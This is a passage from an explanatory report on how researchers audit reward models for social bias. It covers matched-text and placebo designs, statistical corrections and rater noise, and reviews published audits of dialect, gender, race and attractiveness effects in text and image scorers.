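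In placebo tests, Vohra and Ravikiran varied an applicant's hobby or neighbourhood instead of race. The models also ranked these otherwise identical applications equally, so the ties between applicants of different races were not evidence that the models treated race differently from hobby or neighbourhood.

A researcher can easily match length by counting tokens, and can compare oddness using the probabilities that the base model assigns to the edited words. These measurements are more reliable than guesses. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, expected white names to be the easiest to pronounce, but their ten volunteers rated Black names easier on average, 4.89 against 4.60.

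### Using many signals and checking how readers interpret them

If a researcher uses only one name per group, they can't tell whether a difference comes from race or from something else about the two names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each combination of race and gender. Lo rotated names at random and decided in advance not to interpret a difference between groups if names within a group differed by about as much.

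Using more names does not help if they all have the same unwanted association. Morla and colleagues tested 30 names, many of them from Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit. Their volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also judged Black names to be lower in status in 56% of ratings and never did so for white names. They took Hispanic names to belong to people born abroad in 95% of ratings. Ten volunteers recruited by the researchers are not a representative sample, but the result agrees with the larger surveys of names by Gaddis and by Crabtree and colleagues.

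The study asked four language models the same questions. All of them recognised the intended race of every name, but the share of Black names they rated as lower in status ranged from none to 93%. How close the same list of names comes to information equivalence can therefore differ greatly between models. Morla and colleagues attribute any difference they find to the combination of race, status and familiarity.

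In an audit meant to reveal raters' values, people similar to the raters must recognise the signal, such as the race a name suggests, since otherwise it could not have influenced the raters' choices. The reward model must also distinguish the signal, or a null result is uninformative. To check this, a researcher can give the reward model a question about a name and compare its scores for the answers "Black" and "white", or put the question to a chatbot built on the same base model.

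Morla and colleagues warn that when auditors ask a model, its answers may reflect the same associations that the audit is meant to measure. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) goes further and uses names that ChatGPT generated. The paper acknowledges that its researchers didn't check these names with human raters or prediction tools.

Such a check, which asks a model what it associates with a name, shows only whether the model can detect the signal, not whether the signal affects its decisions. In Abdullah X's study, seven of the eight models gave elite surnames a clearly higher probability of high status than common surnames. Yet in five of the eight, the equivalence test ruled out an effect on decisions larger than 0.10 standard deviations.

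### Crossing the signal with status and quality

A factorial design varies several features independently and tests every combination. Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta (2025), in *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response*, propose it to address the problem that names signal more than race. They reanalyse a pilot study in which 96 Californian lawyers received emails from fictitious people seeking help with a drink-driving charge. The emails varied the sender's race, gender and income, and 12 lawyers received each of the eight combinations.

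Lawyers answered 18 of the 48 emails from white senders and 9 of the 48 from Black senders. This gap of 19 percentage points, averaged over the other features, is the main effect of race. The gap was 25 points among senders with low incomes (42% against 17%) and 12.5 points among those with high incomes (33% against 21%). The difference between these two gaps shows the interaction of race and income. Each of these four percentages is based on 24 lawyers, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but a reward model can score enough texts to estimate interactions precisely.

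If assumptions about income had caused the whole gap, stating the income should have closed it. Stating it is only a partial remedy, though, because a reader may doubt the stated income or still associate the name with a poorer family. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* crosses gender with status by using first names and surnames that Chileans associate with high or low status. Lo adds a sentence in which the renter mentions a housing voucher, a signal that doesn't depend on the name. Stated facts may work better with a reward model than in an email audit, because the model always computes its score from the whole text.

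The researcher should also vary response quality independently of the signal, for example by writing an accurate and an inaccurate version of every answer. Neumark's correction used differences in applicants' qualifications to detect unequal spreads. Differences in response quality have a similar use for reward models and also provide a unit for measuring the size of a bias.

### From scores to an estimate

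The simplest outcome is the average difference in score between the two versions, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a predicted rate of choice. However, scores from different models can have different scales. A win rate, the share of pairs in which the model scores one version higher, avoids this problem but discards the size of the difference, so a version that scores 0.01 higher in every pair has a win rate of 100%.

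Reber and colleagues report standardised effects, which divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the scores. These are easier to compare across models, but they depend on which texts the audit includes. Adding some terrible responses would widen the spread of scores and make the same bias look smaller. The raw difference, reported next to the effect of a known flaw such as a factual error, is usually easier to interpret.

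Comparing more groups widens the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores, even if the groups do not differ. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups with the difference between two identical runs. They read the ratio, about 2.4, as a substantial disparity. But if the scores vary only by normally distributed noise, the expected range of six draws is 2.25 times that of two.

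They also found that the comparison breaks down when a model repeats itself almost exactly, because the noise in the denominator approaches zero. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so repeated runs provide no measure of noise. The researcher has to use variation across placebos, signals and prompts instead.

Using only a few names affects how researchers calculate the margin of error. *Auditing a Moving Target* made 5,400 calls to each model per run, but had only three names for each combination of gender and origin. If one name is odd, it affects every call that uses it, so treating the calls as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is. Researchers therefore cluster the errors, because results that share a name or a template (the text into which the signal goes) tend to be correlated.

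An audit of many traits will also produce false alarms. With 36 tests at the 5% level and no real effects, about two should look significant by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of findings that are false. The researcher ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05k/m$, and accepts the first $k$ results. None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons passed, and only one of Lo's 48 did. The researcher has to choose the set of tests in advance, because the choice can affect the result. Morla and colleagues changed their set after noticing that some tests used overlapping data, and the change reduced the number of findings from six to four.

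Before believing a null result, a researcher can add a known difference to the data and check that the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran added a difference of 0.50 places to the rankings and recovered 0.48. When they added 0.05, they recovered 0.03, which was within the margin of error of zero.

### Stronger values or steadier raters?

Heckman and Siegelman's objection to hiring audits depended on the employer's hiring threshold. A reward model's score doesn't involve a threshold, but the labels it was trained on do, because a rater has to choose one of the two responses.

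*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes each judgment as a value $u$ plus random noise of scale $\tau$. The chance that the rater chooses A is then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{\tau}\right)$$

The usual training formula leaves out $\tau$, so the reward model learns the value gap divided by the noise:

| Value gap | Noise scale | Raters who choose A | Learned gap |
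|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 62% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 73% | 1 |

The raters in the first two rows have the same values, but the steadier ones produce a learned gap twice as large. The raters in the first and third rows have different values but produce the same labels, so no amount of this kind of data can distinguish them. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* states that, in choice models generally, the data determine only the product of the scale and the weights people give to each feature, so analysts conventionally set the scale to 1.

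That convention affects comparisons between rater pools, though not predictions of what the same raters would choose. Suppose careful specialists and hurried contractors distrust dialect equally. A reward model trained on the specialists' labels could still penalize dialect twice as much as one trained on the contractors' labels, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the specialists are more prejudiced.

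In one respect, the problem is milder than in hiring, where unequal spreads could create an apparent preference. When two responses are compared, the threshold for choosing one over the other is a difference of zero, so noise that is symmetric and equally strong in every comparison pushes the rate of choice towards 50% but can't create or reverse a preference.

However, the noise may vary in strength because some differences are harder to notice than others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an example in which this reverses a ranking. Suppose that responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. A's advantages are subtle, so raters choose it over each of the others only 55% of the time. B's advantage over C is obvious, so they choose B over C 73% of the time. In each pair, most raters choose the better response. Yet if the three pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry model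 ranks B first because raters choose it over C so often. The best-fitting scores are about 0.63 for B, 0.52 for A and 0 for C.

When rater noise is the same throughout, it divides every learned score gap by the same number, so the ratio between two gaps doesn't change. If dialect lowers the score by 0.3 and a factual error lowers it by 1.2, raters weigh dialect a quarter as heavily as the error, however noisy they are. A researcher can compare this ratio between two rater pools, but not the raw penalties, which also depend on each pool's noise.

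Crossing the signal with quality can also help detect differences in noise between groups. If raters judge responses in dialect less consistently, a factual error will lower the score less in dialect than in standard English. But the same pattern would appear if raters cared less about errors in dialect. To attribute it to noise, the researcher must assume that raters care equally about errors in both, which is the same kind of assumption that Neumark's correction requires.

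Richer labels, such as ratings of how strongly an annotator preferred a response, help only partly. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyzes a dataset with such ratings and supports using them to predict whether another annotator will agree. However, the paper notes that the ratings cannot distinguish a larger gap in value from a larger gap relative to noise.

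If the dataset records who made each label, a model can estimate how steady each rater is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that multiplies a shared score gap by a separate number for each rater. The number is positive for reliable raters, zero for those who choose at random, and negative for those who consistently choose the worse response. Comparing these numbers shows which raters are steadier, but their shared scale is arbitrary. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a similar number for a rater's commitment and proposes checking it with golden questions, whose answers the researchers know.

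Simulation could show how much this matters for a particular audit. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) generates artificial labels with an adjustable level of noise, from random choices to perfect ones. A researcher could simulate raters with a known bias, train reward models on their labels at several noise levels, and see how much the measured penalty shrinks.

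### An invented audit

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a reward model penalises Southern American English. This audit and all its numbers are invented.

The researcher picks ten everyday questions and writes an accurate and an inaccurate answer to each. Every answer contains the standard equivalents of six Southern expressions. Each dialect version replaces one of these with its Southern form, such as "fixing to" for "about to". Each placebo version replaces the same words with an equally long and equally improbable phrase that has no regional association. A panel of readers confirms that the dialect versions sound Southern and the placebos don't. The 20 plain answers, 120 dialect versions and 120 placebo versions make 260 texts to score.

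The table gives the average change in score from the plain answer.

| Expression | Dialect | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| might could | −0.62 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| fixing to | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.40 |
| y'all | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| over yonder | −0.70 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| I reckon | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| done finished | −0.68 | −0.25 | −0.43 |
| **Average** | **−0.50** | **−0.20** | **−0.30** |

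Without the placebos, the researcher would have reported a penalty of 0.50, but unusual wording accounts for 0.20 of it. The remaining gap of 0.30 implies that raters would choose the dialect version over the placebo about 43% of the time.

The audit contains 120 differences between a dialect version and its placebo, with a standard deviation of 0.40. If the differences were independent, the standard error would be $0.40/\sqrt{120}$, or 0.037, and the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.37 to −0.23. But the differences come from only six expressions, whose averages have a standard deviation of 0.15. Clustering by expression gives a standard error of $0.15/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.06, and with so few clusters the interval runs from −0.46 to −0.14. If we also cluster by question, the interval runs from −0.48 to −0.12, and the p-value is 0.008.

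The researcher also tested four other traits and obtained p-values of 0.03, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.60. Including dialect, three of the five p-values are below 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits, from the smallest p-value to the largest, are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so only the result for dialect remains significant.

Finally, the researcher compares the dialect penalty with the penalty for a factual error, which is 1.2 in the placebo versions and 0.8 in the dialect versions. Since the dialect penalty averages 0.30, this gap means it is 0.50 on accurate answers and 0.10 on inaccurate ones. The average dialect penalty is a quarter of the error penalty in the placebo versions and three-eighths of the error penalty in the dialect versions.

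Errors lower the reward less in dialect answers, possibly because the raters judged those answers less consistently or were more forgiving of mistakes in them. Or the training data may have contained too few dialect answers for the reward model to learn how raters treat errors in them.

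## What have audits with matched texts and images found in reward models?

Since 2025, researchers have published several audits of reward models, some with text and some with images. Each lacks at least one control from the invented audit, most often the placebo edits, which limits the conclusions its results can support. Most of the researchers were looking for bias in the models themselves. Tracing that bias to raters requires further evidence, which only some of them collected.

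### Adding "I am a woman" to an answer

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put short statements such as "I am a woman." and "I am a man." in front of answers and measured the effect on reward models' scores. They trained the models themselves on two datasets. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains pairs of comments that people wrote in reply to questions on Reddit, and uses upvotes to infer which comment readers preferred. Anthropic's dataset contains machine-written responses labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness.

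Their reward model takes both answers as input together, unlike a standard one. It scores the pair in both orders, and its preference is the difference between the two scores.

The study defines two metrics. Auto-influence compares two copies of the same answer, one with the phrase $p_1$ in front of it and one with $p_2$. If $w$ is the share of answers for which the model prefers the copy with $p_1$, auto-influence is the size of

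$$\omega(p_1,p_2) = w(p_1,p_2) - 0.5$$

and a model that ignored the phrases would average zero. Cross-influence uses two different answers. The phrase $p_1$ goes on the answer that people preferred and $p_2$ on the other, and the metric is the resulting change in accuracy, meaning how often the model agrees with people:

$$\alpha(p_1,p_2) = \text{acc}(p_1,p_2) - \text{acc}(\text{no phrase},\text{no phrase})$$

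One of the models started from Meta's Llama 2 7B and was trained on a Reddit legal advice forum. It preferred an answer with "I am a woman." to the same answer without the phrase 98.8% of the time, and to the version with "I am a man." 90% of the time. It preferred an answer with "I am black." to the same answer without the phrase 99% of the time, and to the version with "I am white." 79% of the time.

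A win rate of 98.8% could come from a tiny difference in score, but cross-influence shows that this difference was large enough to change which answer the model preferred. When the researchers added "I am a woman." to the less popular answer and nothing to the other, accuracy fell from 79% to 61%. The phrase therefore outweighed the model's preference for the more popular answer in at least 18% of pairs. On a human resources forum, accuracy fell to 47%, below chance, when the more popular answer began with "I am a man." and the less popular one with "I am a woman."

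Models trained on Anthropic's data, by contrast, favoured answers with no phrase over those with either statement of gender. Among the statements of race, "I am white." did about as well as no phrase and "I am black." did worst, the reverse of their order on Reddit. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a human-sounding statement looks unnatural in front of a machine-written response.

To test whether these preferences came from the base models, the researchers gave each base model the same pairs before any preference training. They asked it to complete a sentence naming the better response and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next word. Each base model had its own pattern of preferences. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on Reddit data, the models converged and consistently favoured "woman" and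 "black".

The convergence is good evidence that the training data produced these preferences. It is less conclusive about the starting point, because a reward model has a new output layer, and a base model's word predictions may not show what information is available to that layer. Other preferences do carry over from the base model, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues found for single words.

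Drawing conclusions about the people behind the training data is harder. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their phrases don't reflect how people normally write or how developers collect preference data. Hardly any Reddit voters can have chosen between two answers that differed only in that one opened with the sentence "I am a woman," so the model had to extrapolate from something else in the votes.

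The legal-advice model may have extrapolated from self-disclosure in general. In that model, every statement of identity, including "I am a man." and "I am white.", scored higher than having no such statement. Perhaps the model treated any such opening as a sign that the writer was speaking from experience, which would fit Reddit voters' apparent liking for anecdotes. A placebo such as "I am a tenant." would have tested this.

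Self-disclosure alone can't explain why "woman" scored higher than "man", since both phrases have the same form. But the difference could come from when people choose to mention their gender. If women on Reddit mostly mention it when it gives them relevant experience, and men mostly do so before an objection, comments with "I am a woman" could get more votes even from readers who didn't care about the writer's gender.

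The researchers also tried to remove the bias by adding copies of the training pairs with randomly chosen phrases and the original labels. The differences between the phrases fell to nearly zero. This could mean that the original votes contained almost no information about such phrases, or that the new pairs outnumbered the votes that expressed a real preference.

### Two ways to write a pair in dialect

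Dialect can affect the wording of a whole text, unlike a single phrase that states a trait, such as "I am a woman." *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, and compared it with what the paper calls White Mainstream English.

The main texts came from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. Removing the programming examples left 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Software then translated the prompts and responses into African American Language using ten rules for grammar and ten for pronunciation, which it represents through spelling. Speakers had checked the rules in earlier studies, judging that the pronunciation rules preserved meaning well (4.69 out of 5) but produced texts that sounded only moderately natural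 (3.01 out of 5).

All 17 models gave the mainstream versions higher scores. The average differences ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, which are large effects.

The researchers repeated the comparison with 2,365 pairs written by people. Most pairs consisted of a tweet in African American Language and someone's rewrite of it in mainstream English. Six models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant difference. The table shows results for five of the models. Positive numbers indicate a preference for mainstream English.

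| Reward model | Machine-translated pairs | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| tulu-2-dpo-7b | 0.48 | −0.49 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 0.47 | −0.65 |

If the scores reflected a stable dislike of the dialect, the sign should not depend on who wrote the pairs. It may instead depend on which version was altered, which is the African American Language version in the machine-translated pairs and the mainstream version in the pairs from Twitter.

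Suppose a reward model takes $\delta$ off the score for dialect and $e$ off for any awkwardness that an alteration introduces. The measured preference for mainstream English would be

$$\text{machine-translated: } \delta + e \qquad\qquad \text{human-written: } \delta - e$$

Invented penalties of 0.1 for dialect and 0.5 for alteration would give 0.6 and −0.4, close to the results for tulu-2-dpo-7b. Averaging the two columns wouldn't recover the real penalties, because a person's rewrite probably introduces less awkwardness than a set of rules does. But the example shows how a small dialect penalty, or none, could produce a large penalty on one set of texts and a bonus on the other. RATE's double rewrite, which Reber and colleagues designed for this kind of problem, would have altered both versions.

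The translations contain features that a reward model could mistake for errors. One translated response invites the user to "uploat" blood test results. The spelling may follow a pronunciation rule, but in a chatbot's written answer it looks like a typo.

The human-written pairs come from tweets, which are unlike the text that reward models usually score. Tweets also answer no question, so the researchers had to leave the prompt empty. The two texts in each pair match less closely in meaning than those in rule-based pairs. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) measured this similarity with a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. On a scale where 1 is identical, the Twitter pairs scored 0.92, while pairs from a related rule-based system scored above 0.98. Randomly swapping letters in a tweet changed its measured meaning less than the human rewrite did.

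Elle also tested reward models and found that their preferences about dialect were unstable. The models gave higher scores to isolated word fragments that occur only in the African American texts than to those that occur only in the standard texts. In full reasoning problems, however, they penalized the dialect, and the penalties varied with the task and the model.

Mire and colleagues report two further results that use only the machine-translated texts. The 17 reward models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate at picking the better of two responses when the texts were in African American Language, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. This comparison assumes that people would have preferred the same response after translation. The models also favoured mainstream responses by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations when the prompt was in African American Language, compared with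 0.39 to 0.96 when the prompt was mainstream, so they gave little or no extra reward for matching the user's dialect.

These findings matter to speakers of African American Language whatever their cause, because a chatbot trained on such scores would learn to avoid text that resembles the translations. But they are weak evidence about raters. Mire and colleagues found that the dialect is scarce in preference datasets, so raters seldom had the chance to reward or punish it. The models may mostly be extrapolating from judgments about spelling, grammar and tone in mainstream English.

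### The same response for a different user

Unlike the two studies above, which changed the response, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed the person asking in their paper *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in describing someone as Black or white, or as female or male. They kept the pairs in which this difference should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model generated 16 responses to each prompt, and a reward model from the Skywork series scored every response under both versions of the prompt.

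Identical responses scored 0.243 points higher on average under the white prompt than under the Black one, and 0.236 higher under the male prompt than under the female one. The white prompt produced the higher score in 69.0% of comparisons and the male prompt in 73.8%.

These apparently clear signs of prejudice provide almost no evidence about raters, because each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary constant, as Demir and colleagues acknowledge.

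A more informative result appears when the responses are divided according to the prompt for which the language model wrote them.

| Change in score | Written for the white or male prompt | Written for the Black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| From Black to white prompt | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| From female to male prompt | +0.379 | +0.088 |

Responses written for the white prompt gained 0.178 more from the switch than responses written for the Black prompt did. Any constant attached to a prompt cancels out of this difference. For gender, the difference is 0.291. By the Bradley–Terry formula, if two such responses were equally likely to win under one prompt, the better-fitting one would win under the other prompt about 54% of the time for race and 57% for gender.

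So the reward model favours somewhat different answers for different people, even where the researchers judged that they should be the same. The effect is small, but reinforcement learning can amplify it. When Demir and colleagues trained a language model on the reward model's scores in the ordinary way, its answers to the two groups became more different.

The experiment cannot show whether raters wanted answers tailored to the user's race or gender. They may have rewarded answers that fitted the prompt in general, and the reward model may have generalized this pattern to race and gender. The researchers did not test this explanation with a placebo, such as describing the user as left-handed. They also used only one reward model, and its developers used both AI and people to curate its preference data, so any preference for tailored answers could have come from the AI.

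### Conflicting results from pictures

Reward models for images take a caption and an image and return a score. PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS series learned from people's choices between generated images. PickScore and two versions of HPS started from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP can also score how well an image fits a caption, so it provides a baseline trained without preference data.

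*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used three collections of images in which the same scene or face appears with people of different races and genders. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of white people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even when the caption was unflattering, such as one describing a dishonest person. The ranking therefore didn't simply reflect an association between white people and good qualities.

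Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) reached a different result for race with other pictures in *From Preferences to Prejudice*. They generated images of people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, such as baking or fishing, and scored the images against captions that mentioned only "a person". They then converted the scores into each group's share of the total, so equal treatment would give every group one seventh. White people's share was 1.8 percentage points above that with CLIP and 4.2 points below it with HPSv2.0, so training on human choices had moved the scores a little away from white people.

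Differences in the images could explain the conflict. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their matched images also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and backgrounds. The choice of images also affected the results in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), which describes tests of four image scorers on 54 synthetic faces and 210 real ones. On the synthetic faces, the scorers seemed to prefer darker skin. On the real ones, the scores fell about equally whether the researchers made the skin lighter or darker, because the scorers treated any change to the original pixels as a loss of quality. The dialect results may have a similar cause.

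Scorers can also learn social patterns from ordinary captioned photographs, without any raters. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that CLIP generally ranked Black people last. VQAScore, which asks a question-answering model whether an image shows what the caption describes, ranked white people above Black people for flattering captions and below them for unflattering ones. Across the scorers, men's faces tended to score higher for occupations held mostly by men in the US, and women's faces for those held mostly by women.

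The researchers then used the scorers to improve generated images step by step. With HPS, 89% of the images that initially showed non-white people ended up showing someone who appeared white, compared with 36% with CLIP. The researchers gave the two scorers different weights, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, and the difference may not come from HPS's preference data.

### Comparing the scores with people's choices

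Of these audits, only Cai and colleagues' also examined the human choices used to train the reward models. They looked for pairs in which one image showed a man and the other showed a woman doing the same activity. In HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2.0, annotators favoured men for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of website visitors' choices used to train PickScore, people favoured women for 11 of 18 activities.

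The reward models were biased in the same direction as their data. The table shows the average score for images of men minus the average for women, in standard deviations.

| Scorer | Training choices | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | −0.07 |
| HPSv2.0 | HPDv2, leaning towards men | +0.60 |
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic, leaning towards women | −0.12 |
| HPSv2.1 | Unreleased | −0.10 |

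Because all four models share the same base, the 0.67 gap between CLIP and HPSv2.0 must come from the additional training. This is among the best evidence so far that a reward model's scores can reflect a leaning in people's choices. PickScore's result adds little, since CLIP already favoured women and training moved the score by only 0.04.

The evidence from the labels is weaker than it looks in the table. If annotators had no preference and each activity were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. The images in these pairs weren't matched either, so an annotator may have chosen the man because his picture was sharper or fitted the caption better.

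The labels and the scores differ on ethnicity. Cai and colleagues report a strong preference for white people in both datasets, at 43% and 40%. These figures appear to be shares of the preferred images, which would also be high if most of the images in the datasets showed white people. That would explain why training on HPDv2 did not move the scores towards white people.

A second experiment by the same researchers replaced the annotators' choices with artificial ones. They made 2.94 million pairs of images, each with one image of a man and one of a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same activity. They always marked the man's image as preferred in one dataset and the woman's in the other. Both datasets also included over half a million ordinary pairs from HPDv2. Reward models trained on the two datasets favoured men by 1.53 and women by 0.74, respectively.

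The audit therefore recovered the direction of a known bias but not its size. Equal and opposite labels moved the score from CLIP's starting point by 1.60 in one direction and only 0.67 in the other. If perfectly consistent labels can produce such different shifts, the size of a gap in a reward model's scores is a poor guide to how strongly its raters felt.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested people and reward models for the same bias. They asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though two in each set were photographs of real people. One group ranked the faces by image quality and the other by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, all participants rated each face's attractiveness.

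Participants tended to rank the more attractive of the two real people higher, even when the instructions mentioned only quality. The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instructions (p = 0.028). The cause is somewhat uncertain because participants ranked the faces before judging their attractiveness, and ranking a face highly may have led them to call it attractive.

To test the reward models, the researchers used software to strengthen or weaken 40 features one at a time in 100 photographs, including attractiveness, age and hair colour. Attractiveness was the feature most strongly correlated with scores in four of the five models trained on human preferences, at 0.49 to 0.68. It was not among the five strongest features for CLIP or for LAION-Aesthetics, another scorer the researchers used as a control.

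This design also avoids the problem with edited skin tones. The edits raised and lowered attractiveness by equal amounts, so a penalty for editing itself would lower the scores at both ends and leave the correlation near zero. The software may still have changed other traits too, such as apparent age.

ImageReward was the exception among the five, with attractiveness only fourth, at a correlation of 0.30. Its developers told annotators to judge each image's fidelity, harmlessness and match to its caption, while the instructions for the other datasets left more room for personal taste. This matches the effect of the instructions on the 47 participants, and suggests that some of what a reward model learns from raters depends on what its developers asked them to judge. But ImageReward also has a different base model and different training images, and one exception isn't enough to separate these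 possible causes.

### Which audits reach the raters?

All these audits found that reward models' scores can change with a social signal when the rest of the content stays roughly the same, but the groups that benefit differ between models. Models trained on Reddit votes scored "I am black." higher than "I am white.", and models trained on Anthropic's data did the reverse. HPSv2.0 scored images of men higher, while PickScore, built on the same base model, scored images of women slightly higher. These reversals contradict any general claim that reward models share society's prejudices or have overcorrected for them.

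The audits by Cai and colleagues and by Mannering and colleagues provide the most evidence about people, because they examined people's choices as well as scores and included scorers never trained on preference data. However, Mannering and colleagues' participants were not the annotators whose preferences were used to train the models. Their study shows that some people share a bias found in the scores, which makes the annotators a plausible source of it. Cai and colleagues did study the relevant annotators, but with unmatched images.

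The study of prefixes traces a preference to the training data but no further. The audits by Mire, Demir and Abdel Magid and their colleagues describe how reward models behave, and their results are compatible with many different rater pools. None of the text audits examined how raters had labelled responses that contained the signal in question. Surveys are another way to bring people into the comparison, and *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used them to examine whose opinions reward models share.

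## How much do a reward model's values come from its base model?

Two reward models trained on the same choices by raters can still score an answer differently if they started from different base models, because each base model had already learned from a large amount of text. The raters can't have caused that difference, but a researcher who examined only one of the reward models could not tell which of its values came from the raters and which came from its base model.

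### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues (2025) studied how ten reward models score one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Their method, which they call exhaustive token search, ranks a model's whole vocabulary, so the result doesn't depend on which answers the researchers thought to try. The arbitrary constant in the scores doesn't affect the ranking because all the answers respond to the same prompt.

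One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", which means the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity", "discovery" and "imagination". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code, along with "homosexuals".

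Whether two models shared a base model explained 27% of the variation in how similar their rankings were. When the researchers also controlled for developer, size and position on a public leaderboard, leaderboard position accounted for most of this effect. The base model could still be responsible, because it was hard to separate from leaderboard position. All six Llama-based models placed between 10th and 20th, and three of the four Gemma-based ones placed in the top five.

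The wording of the question also mattered. When it asked for the greatest thing, eight of the ten models distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, but in only five models. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few, such as "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. A high score can therefore mean that a word is a suitable kind of answer, rather than that it names something the model's training favoured.

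Common words tended to score higher, which would happen if the base model's knowledge of word frequency had affected the rewards. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of this. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items taken from Wikipedia and choose which they "rank higher". The data contained 1.8 million choices by 12,515 visitors. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.29 between a model and the visitors, so they agreed on about 65% of pairs. Two models agreed with each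 other on about 78% of pairs.

Visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. The largest gaps involved sexual content and the item "Black people", which visitors ranked about 203rd out of some 7,500 items and the models ranked 6,591st. The visitors weren't the models' raters or a representative sample of any population, and they also saw pictures. The comparison shows that the models' rankings differ from one group's judgments, but it doesn't show whether they differ from the raters' judgments.

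A further search, for answers two or three tokens long, helps interpret the low scores for names of groups. In one Gemma-based model, the token "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the question about the greatest thing and the question about the worst thing. If the model had learned hostility towards Jews, the word should have scored well as an answer to the question about the worst thing. Low scores on both questions fit better with a general avoidance of the word, which training against hateful text could produce.

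### Love and freedom

In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues tested whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" was part of a broader pattern. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and ran them on ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated, rather than picking out striking words by eye. One list covers agency, which concerns individual goals (success, skill, freedom), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, friends, family).

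When answering the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the negative questions, as expected if the rankings reflect what the models treat as good. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, conventionally a medium effect, and the two groups' rankings overlapped considerably.

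The Llama-based models' lean towards agency is also only relative to the Gemma-based models. On average, their ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The Gemma-based models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

A second list covers five moral concerns. For positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may have more to do with a general tendency to rank such words highly as answers than with moral values.

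Some of the difference between the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models could come from size, and testing more prompts would not rule this out. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models had more than eight billion. The developers also used different data and methods, although three of them had each trained models on both bases.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

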